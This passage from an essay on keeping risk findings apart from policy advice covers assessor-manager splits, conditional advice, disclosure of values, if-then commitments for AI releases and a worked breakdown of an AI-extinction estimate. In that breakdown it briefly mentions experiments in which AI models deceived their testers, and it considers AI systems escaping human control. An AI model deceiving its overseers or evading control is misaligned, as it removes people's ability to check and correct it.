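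Field also gave each participant one of four readings, chosen at random, and asked for their views again afterwards. Answers moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the readings had an effect. Because beliefs about risk barely changed, the experiment can't show whether changing them would alter the policy people want. The sample is also limited, because only about one in ten of the 1,090 people he emailed replied, roughly ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

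A version of Campbell and Kay's experiment would be more informative. Researchers could give every participant the same forecast of a 10% chance of extinction and pair it at random with a ban on superintelligence, a licensing law or public money for safety research. If people who read about the ban then thought extinction less likely than the others did, their opinion of the policy would have changed their opinion of the risk.

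### Trust and logic

This evidence suggests that leaving policy out of their reports protects experts somewhat from losing trust, but mainly when they would otherwise have backed a party or measure that their audience strongly opposes. The claim that advice generally destroys trust is false, at least for a single statement by an unfamiliar scientist. Du Bois's hope that the public will trust science that keeps values out is harder to assess, because people in these experiments could see what a scientist said about values or policy but not whether values had affected his research.

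Staying silent about policy may not prevent solution aversion either. Campbell and Kay attribute part of Republicans' everyday scepticism to the most discussed remedies, which Republicans know about before they open a report. Likewise, if the engineer publishes only her 5% figure, the farmer can still work out that somebody will soon propose clearing the valley.

Trust is not always worth protecting. Ratings of Wilson and Spence measure whether people found them credible, and a dishonest engineer who hides her campaign for evacuation might be rated highly. If her wishes did influence her estimate, residents are right to trust her less after she admits it.

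None of these experiments could settle whether a recommendation follows from findings alone. Pairing Campbell and Kay's temperature forecast with a carbon tax did not change the forecast's meaning or accuracy, so readers' doubts about the forecast are not evidence that it contains a value judgment. Even if every reader had assessed the forecast without considering the tax, the case for the tax would still have needed a value premise. Similarly, if a poll found that most people go straight from "AI could kill everyone" to "governments should ban it", that would not make the inference valid.

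## Ways to keep findings and advice apart

The engineer can leave her recommendation out of the report, but the mayor still needs advice from somebody. Governments, scientists and philosophers have devised several procedures for giving advice without presenting a value judgment as a measurement. Most of these procedures work well at one or two of the points where values enter and badly at the rest.

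### Assessors and managers

In the 1970s American regulators fought bitter battles over saccharin, asbestos and other substances, and some of their critics wanted a separate scientific body to assess the risks. Congress ordered a study of the idea. The committee's answer, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), distinguished *risk assessment*, which describes a danger, from *risk management*, which chooses what to do about it. For a toxic chemical the work runs as follows:

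1. Scientists determine whether the chemical causes a particular illness.
2. They work out how the chance of illness rises with the dose.
3. They estimate how much of the chemical people are exposed to, with or without controls.
4. They describe the resulting risk and how uncertain it is.
5. Officials combine this description with engineering data and with social, economic and political concerns, and choose a regulation.

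The committee recognized that steps 1 to 4 also involve policy. At each step, scientists have to make choices where the evidence has gaps, as the toxicologists did when they had to decide whether dioxin has a safe dose. The committee called these choices *risk assessment policy* and proposed to settle them beforehand in *inference guidelines*. A guideline might name the mathematical model that every agency must use to estimate the effects of low doses from data on high ones, unless unusual evidence justifies an exception. Assessors would also write down why they chose one inference over another, and independent scientists would review the major assessments.

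The committee wanted a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessment and management, but advised against moving the assessors to a separate organisation. It had compared four agencies and found no clear advantage in any arrangement. A separate body would respond more slowly to regulators' needs and would have the same sparse data.

This procedure takes the final decision away from the assessor. It also makes the standard of evidence less arbitrary, because officials choose it once, in public, for all chemicals. But whoever writes a guideline that assumes there is no safe dose has chosen to risk false alarms rather than missed hazards, and a minister who reads only the number at the end of step 4 may never learn this. The four steps also don't specify which harms to assess, so an agency that asks only how many cancers a chemical causes won't learn about its other effects.

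### Asking the valley first

Thirteen years later, another committee argued in the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* that describing a risk itself involves "complex, value-laden judgments", and that the people affected should help make them. It recommended alternating between analysis by specialists and discussion among specialists, officials and the affected parties. The discussion starts when they formulate the problem, and continues as they choose the options and outcomes to study and as they interpret the results.

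In the valley, the mayor would call a meeting before the engineer took any core samples. The farmer might ask how likely it is that only his lower field will flood, and a teacher might ask how many minutes' warning the school would get. The engineer would add both questions to her study. When she returned with the first results, somebody might ask whether sirens could replace an evacuation, which she had not considered.

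This improves the choice of endpoint more than any other procedure here. It can also make the findings more accurate, since residents know things that specialists don't. Douglas (2017), in *Science, Values, and Citizens*, cites the sociologist Brian Wynne's study of British sheep farmers, who understood how their sheep grazed when the experts were wrong about it.

The committee acknowledged that in many of its examples nobody had carefully evaluated the process and success had no clear definition. It also accepted that concerns about the approach's practicality were legitimate. Somebody also has to decide whom to invite. The mayor can fit everyone in the valley into a school hall, but everyone alive has a stake in whether AI causes human extinction. Residents who agree on every question may still disagree about the evacuation once they have the answers.

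### Advice with an "if"

An adviser can avoid choosing for people by giving *conditional advice*, as Weber recommended. She lists the aims her listeners might have, works out which option serves each, and lets them decide which aim is theirs. The engineer might write, "If you would accept at most a 1% chance that the dam fails while people live below it, leave. If you would accept 20%, you can stay." Medical panels that use the GRADE system do something similar. When they label a recommendation "conditional", they mean that patients with different values may reasonably choose differently, and that the doctor should help each one decide.

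Conditional advice solves the logical problem of getting from "is" to "ought" because the reader supplies the value premise. But such advice can easily be true and still not help. For example, "If you want nobody to drown, clear the valley" doesn't help people who also want to keep the valley's farms, as nearly everyone does. The condition has to state how much of one goal a person would give up for the other, and few people know that about themselves until they face the choice.

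The adviser also decides which conditions to print. If she lists only a 1% and a 2% limit, every reader will conclude that he ought to leave. Conditional advice doesn't remove the values that influenced her earlier choices, such as how to define "failure".

### Drawing a map

Conditional advice takes people's aims as fixed, but people often change an aim when they find out what it requires. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, built a procedure around this. Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist, was then co-chair of the IPCC's working group on reducing emissions, and he and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch wanted assessments to be relevant to policy without prescribing one. They compared researchers to mapmakers:

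1. Policymakers and others say what they want, such as a limit on global warming.
2. Researchers map several different routes to it.
3. They work out the practical consequences of each route, including its effects on other aims. PIK's *A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments*, a summary from the institute where Edenhofer worked, mentions food supply, energy security and the fight against poverty.
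4. If a route would have severe side effects, everyone reconsiders the route and also the goal.
5. Policymakers choose, and researchers redraw the map as they learn what happens.

Suppose one route to a strict climate target requires growing fuel crops on a vast scale, and researchers find that this would double the price of bread. Politicians might then prefer a route with more nuclear power, or accept a slightly warmer world, but they would not see that choice in a report that took the target as given.

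A map helps with the decision rule because it shows what else people would have to give up under each option. It also makes it harder for an expert to present her favourite policy as the only one. But nobody can map every option, and researchers who leave out a carbon tax or a pause in AI development remove it from the debate without arguing against it. Politicians can also reject parts of the map. Edenhofer helped lead the preparation of an IPCC report, and at a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, governments deleted figures from its summary that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures were descriptive, but some governments feared what others would infer from them about who should pay.

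### One calculation, several sets of values

When a value judgment affects a number, researchers can repeat the calculation under different judgments and publish all the results. For example, economists who estimate the damage from carbon dioxide have to decide how much a loss in the distant future matters now. They express this as a *discount rate*, the percentage by which they reduce the value of a loss for each year of delay. At 5% a year, a loss of $100 a century from now counts as about 76 cents today. At 2.5%, it counts as about $8.50.

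In 2010 a working group of US government agencies estimated the damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide emitted that year. It got about $5 with a discount rate of 5%, $21 with 3% and $35 with 2.5%. An official who thought that her great-grandchildren's losses should count for more could use the $35 and needn't dispute any of the climate science. (Some economists base the rate on what investors earn, so they would deny that it expresses a judgment about future people. Using investors' choices to weigh harm to people who aren't born yet is still a value judgment.)

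This applies Alexandrova's check on rival definitions to a number instead of a hypothesis. It works when one or two value judgments account for most of the difference and researchers can vary them separately. With ten such judgments and three positions on each, they would have to publish 59,049 results to cover every combination. Readers also want a single figure. The working group asked agencies to consider its whole range, but it called the 3% result the "central value", and people tend to quote a central value.

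### Telling people your values, or using theirs

Researchers who cannot repeat the work for every reader can at least disclose the values they used. For example, a researcher might state that she considered missing a danger worse than raising a false alarm. Readers can then look for experts who share their own priorities.

Douglas defends trusting scientists who share one's values. Her example is a dispute over neonicotinoids, a class of pesticides that may harm bees. Some scientists thought the evidence of harm was good enough to act on, while others objected that the studies had used unrealistically high doses. She argues that people who care most about bees can rationally rely on scientists who do too, because those scientists will require as much evidence as they would themselves. A farmer worried about pests can rationally rely on scientists who share that concern.

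Her argument is sound as long as the two groups of scientists differ only about the standard. If the scientists who love bees are also worse at statistics, the bee-lover should rely on somebody else. A person who trusts only like-minded experts may also never hear about a mistake that they all share. Disclosure therefore deals with the standard of evidence, and only for readers who can also judge competence. (Its effect on trust seems to be small, judging by the larger and later of the two experiments on Dr Spence.)

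Disclosure can't supply research that nobody has done. Douglas describes parents who accept that vaccines do not cause autism but want to know what makes a particular child prone to a rare, serious side effect. Researchers have concentrated on whether vaccines are safe and effective for whole populations, so doctors have no good answer. Doctors could honestly explain that priority to the parents, who still wouldn't know whether their own child is at risk.

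The philosopher Andrew Schroeder thinks disclosure is not enough even where the research exists. In *Democratic Values: A Better Foundation for Public Trust in Science* (2021), he argues that scientists who can't avoid a value judgment should use the values of the public or its representatives. The engineer would first check whether she has to make a value judgment, for instance because her official form offers only "1% to 5%" and "5% to 20%". She would then look in laws, surveys or the decisions of elected councils for evidence of what the public values. If the town's safety code treats a missed danger as ten times worse than a false alarm, she would use that ratio for her main result, even if her own ratio were two to one.

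Using the public's values protects a resident from an engineer's personal preferences, and it works for people who have no time to compare experts. Its main weakness is that the public does not have one set of values. A farmer may get a result based on priorities he voted against, and he will need a second result based on his own. Surveys may also show that most people have never thought about the question. Somebody has to decide which values to exclude, since a decent government would not want scientists to adopt a majority's racist aims. For AI, it is also unclear which public to ask, since American companies are taking risks that would affect people in Peru.

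Schroeder himself had pointed out in a 2017 article that a scientist who must use values she rejects may in effect have to argue for a policy she thinks is wrong. That is another real burden, though judges and civil servants accept a similar one, and she can still campaign against the policy in her own name.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Those procedures assume that the expert has fairly solid findings to report. One problem with estimates of the risk of human extinction is that a single percentage doesn't show how much of the estimate rests on evidence. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends borrowing a method from risk analysis that separates the part that rests on evidence from the part that doesn't.

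He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your *Belief* in a star is 1/6, because you have evidence that one of the six sides has a star. The *Plausibility* of a star is what remains after you subtract the evidence against it, which is 4/6 because two sides are blank. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance. If you have to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

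Applied to AI, an expert gives three numbers that add up to one. They are the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and her ignorance. An official gets them by asking two questions in addition to the usual one: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? Lohn shows that one probability can stand for very different states of knowledge:

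| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Expert B | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

A minister should react differently to these two experts, because more research is unlikely to change A's mind but could move B's estimate almost anywhere.

The method improves the report of the evidence but doesn't settle how to act on it. Suppose the authorities in the valley will evacuate at a 5% risk, and an expert gives them a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Their threshold falls between the two numbers, just as it fell within the engineer's range of 2% to 12%, so they need a value judgment about how to treat ignorance. Officials will focus on the 32% if they fear missing a disaster, and on the 3% if they fear a false alarm. Lohn expects that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers"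 may encourage more aggressive policies.

The combined figure also depends on the analyst's choices. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If an analyst treats the rest of each expert's confidence as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If she treats it as evidence against a catastrophe, their combined Belief is about 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules she uses. Lohn's formula for converting the three numbers back into a probability divides the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it. An expert with slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it would therefore get a probability of 100%, which is absurd. Lohn admits that combining evidence this way can lead to strange results and that experts would still be putting numbers on something nobody knows. The two extra questions are worth asking even if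 an official doesn't use the formulas.

### Labelling the premises

An analyst can also break existing arguments into premises and sort those by type. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, collected arguments about the risks and effects of AI from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. Two language models independently broke each argument into premises, and a third merged their answers. The models labelled every premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or an evaluation. They also added premises that a speaker needed but had not stated. *Why They Disagree* then compared optimists with pessimists to find the premises at which their arguments first diverged.

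Speakers left 42.5% of the evaluations and 39.7% of the definitions unstated, but only about 9% of the facts. That fits the engineer's report, in which she gave the 5% figure but omitted the value premise.

On extinction and similar dangers, 40% of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about evaluations. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether anyone could recover from a failure.

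Values matter to AI policy, even if they don't come up in every debate about it. People who agree that extinction is terrible may still disagree about what to give up to avoid it, but that question may not come up while they are debating whether the danger is real. On jobs, however, a comparison of the views of OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio found that two of their four basic disagreements were about values. Altman thought the change was not a cause for concern, while Dalio called for a serious plan.

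Of the tools here, only this method shows readers where the value premises are in arguments already in circulation. It doesn't show whether a premise is true. When a model fills in an unstated premise, the result is a guess at what the speaker meant, and Koçak and colleagues assume for this purpose that each speaker is coherent. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This supports the extraction, but the speakers might have put their values differently if asked.

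### A code for safety research

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes eight rules for researchers to apply before publication, each scored 0, 1 or 2. Under the three that bear directly on findings and advice, researchers should match the strength of every claim to the evidence for it, label conjecture as conjecture, and state what a claim does and does not imply for a decision. Navaie asks more of researchers when the stakes are higher. Someone exploring an idea need only label her conjectures, list her uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, while someone whose claim will justify releasing a model should normally follow all eight rules and have outsiders try to refute it.

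Navaie tried out a few simple markers of good practice on ten papers. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. As he says, ten papers scored by one person are not enough to estimate a percentage for the field. The results do suggest that writing a paragraph of caveats is much easier than finding someone to repeat the work.

These rules help researchers choose their words and state evidence honestly, and they would have prevented many of the confusions about "could" and "will" in September 2026. But the code also contains a value judgment about how much evidence is enough. Navaie wants researchers to scrutinise every safety claim as though it were false, and holds that "any non-zero catastrophic failure rate is presumptively unacceptable" until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. This standard accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer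 real dangers. That may well be the right choice for a technology that could kill everyone, but a critic who thinks delay causes deaths could reject it and still follow the rest of the code.

### Deciding before the results arrive

An *if-then commitment* sets the response to a finding before anyone has made the finding. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to popularise the idea, described it roughly this way in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if an AI model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not. The developer or a government first names the capability, the test for it and the protections. Testers then run the test, and if they find the capability, the response follows without a new debate about values.

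With the nerve-agent test, a company might promise in January not to release any model that gives complete instructions in five or more of 1,000 attempts. The testers then only have to count those attempts. If a profitable model gives complete instructions six times in June, the sales department cannot argue that six is too few to matter, because the company has already stated its decision rule and its standard of evidence.

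A commitment to add protections when a model reaches a set trigger depends on how well the trigger is chosen. A company can choose a test that its models will not fail for years, or one that misses the danger. Results may also depend on scoring rules that nobody fixed in advance. For example, a commitment to add protections at a time horizon of 100 hours would not have settled whether to add them for GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR's estimates fell both above and below 100 hours.

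A company's promise lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it. In 2026, Anthropic dropped an if-then commitment to halt development. A developer may have good reason to change a commitment, such as learning that the trigger was badly chosen. But if it can make the change alone, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or just finds the promise inconvenient. A law with the same content would be harder to change.

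### Rewriting a warning

Suppose Mira, a computer scientist, writes: "There is a 10% chance AI kills us all, so governments must halt frontier training." Her editor asks her to take the sentence apart. The result might read as follows, with invented figures throughout:

1. **Outcome and time span.** "I am forecasting that by the end of 2045 no human being will be alive, because AI systems will have killed everyone without any person intending it. I leave out wars that people start with the help of AI, and futures in which machines rule over survivors."
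2. **Policy assumptions.** "I put the chance at 10% if governments do not halt frontier training and otherwise regulate AI much as they do now. By frontier training I mean any training run that uses more computing power than the largest one completed before 2027."
3. **Basis of the estimate.** "The 10% is my degree of belief. I see a 50% chance that somebody builds AI systems able to kill everyone by 2045, a 40% chance that such systems would escape human control, and a 50% chance that they would then kill everyone. Multiplying the three gives 10%. Experiments in which models deceived their testers lend some support to the 40%. For the other two I have only general arguments. Other defensible inputs give results from 2% to 30%."
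4. **Expected effect of a halt.** "I have in mind a treaty that stops frontier training worldwide from 2028 to 2037, and I give it an even chance of holding. If it held, researchers would have time to learn how to control these systems, and the risk would fall to 4%. If it broke down, secret projects would take fewer precautions, and the risk would rise to 12%. The average is 8%, so I expect the treaty to lower the risk by two percentage points. I also expect it to delay new medicines and so cause 40 million deaths."
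5. **Value premises.** "A death from a delayed medicine is as bad as a death caused by AI. I count only people who are alive today. Governments should minimise expected deaths even when the probabilities are rough. They may punish companies that break the treaty, and it is fair to ask patients to wait."
6. **Recommendation.** "So governments ought to negotiate this treaty."

The original sentence suggested that a halt would remove a 10% risk. Mira expects it to reduce that risk by only two percentage points, and thinks there is an even chance that the treaty will make things worse. Her argument still holds, because two percentage points of 8 billion people is 160 million expected deaths, four times the number she expects from delayed medicines. But readers can now see how much her argument depends on whether the treaty holds. Given her values and other estimates, signing is worthwhile only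 if the chance of that is above about 31%.

The rewrite also lets people disagree with her precisely:

| Reader | Change to Mira's argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A diplomat | The treaty has only a 10% chance of holding. | The risk rises to 11.2%, so he opposes the treaty. |
| A libertarian | The state may not punish people for training models. | She opposes it, whatever the risk. |
| A longtermist, who gives great weight to future generations | A further 92 billion people, not yet born, count as much as those alive now. | The expected gain rises to 2 billion lives, so he supports it more strongly than Mira does. |

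Only the diplomat disputes a forecast, so Mira could try to change his mind with evidence about how earlier arms treaties turned out. The same evidence would not change the libertarian's mind.

If an official asked Lohn's two questions, Mira might answer that the evidence for extinction has a strength of 0.01 and the evidence against it 0.09, and that the remaining 0.90 is ignorance. This answer is consistent with 10%, and it lets Mira warn the official that the figure could change a great deal.

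The first four items are meant to be factual, and the fifth holds the values. But Mira could not move all her value judgments into the fifth. She had to choose an outcome to forecast, and she chose everyone's death rather than permanent rule by machines because she thought it was the clearest disaster. In item 4 she counted deaths from delayed medicines but left out lost income and the freedom to do research. Readers can see these choices and ask for other figures, but she would have to choose what to include in those too.

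Mira also has to decide whether the treaty is "holding" if one country secretly trains a single model slightly above the limit. She could define a breach as any run more than 10% over the limit, but choosing the 10% would take a value judgment, as choosing the cut-off for obesity does.

She also had to decide when to stop working on the estimate and which inputs to call "defensible". Like the engineer, she could have protected herself by giving a wider range, but a minister would have learned less from it.

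The hardest judgments to disclose are the ones other people made. Mira relies on experiments about deception because researchers worried about deception and companies gave them access to models. If they had spent those years testing whether models can be reliably corrected, she might have had more evidence on the other side. She can mention this in item 3, but she can't say what the missing experiments would have found. Her editor could ask someone who doubts the danger to make a separate estimate. Comparing the two would show how much Mira's own choices affect her estimate, but both would rely on the same experiments.
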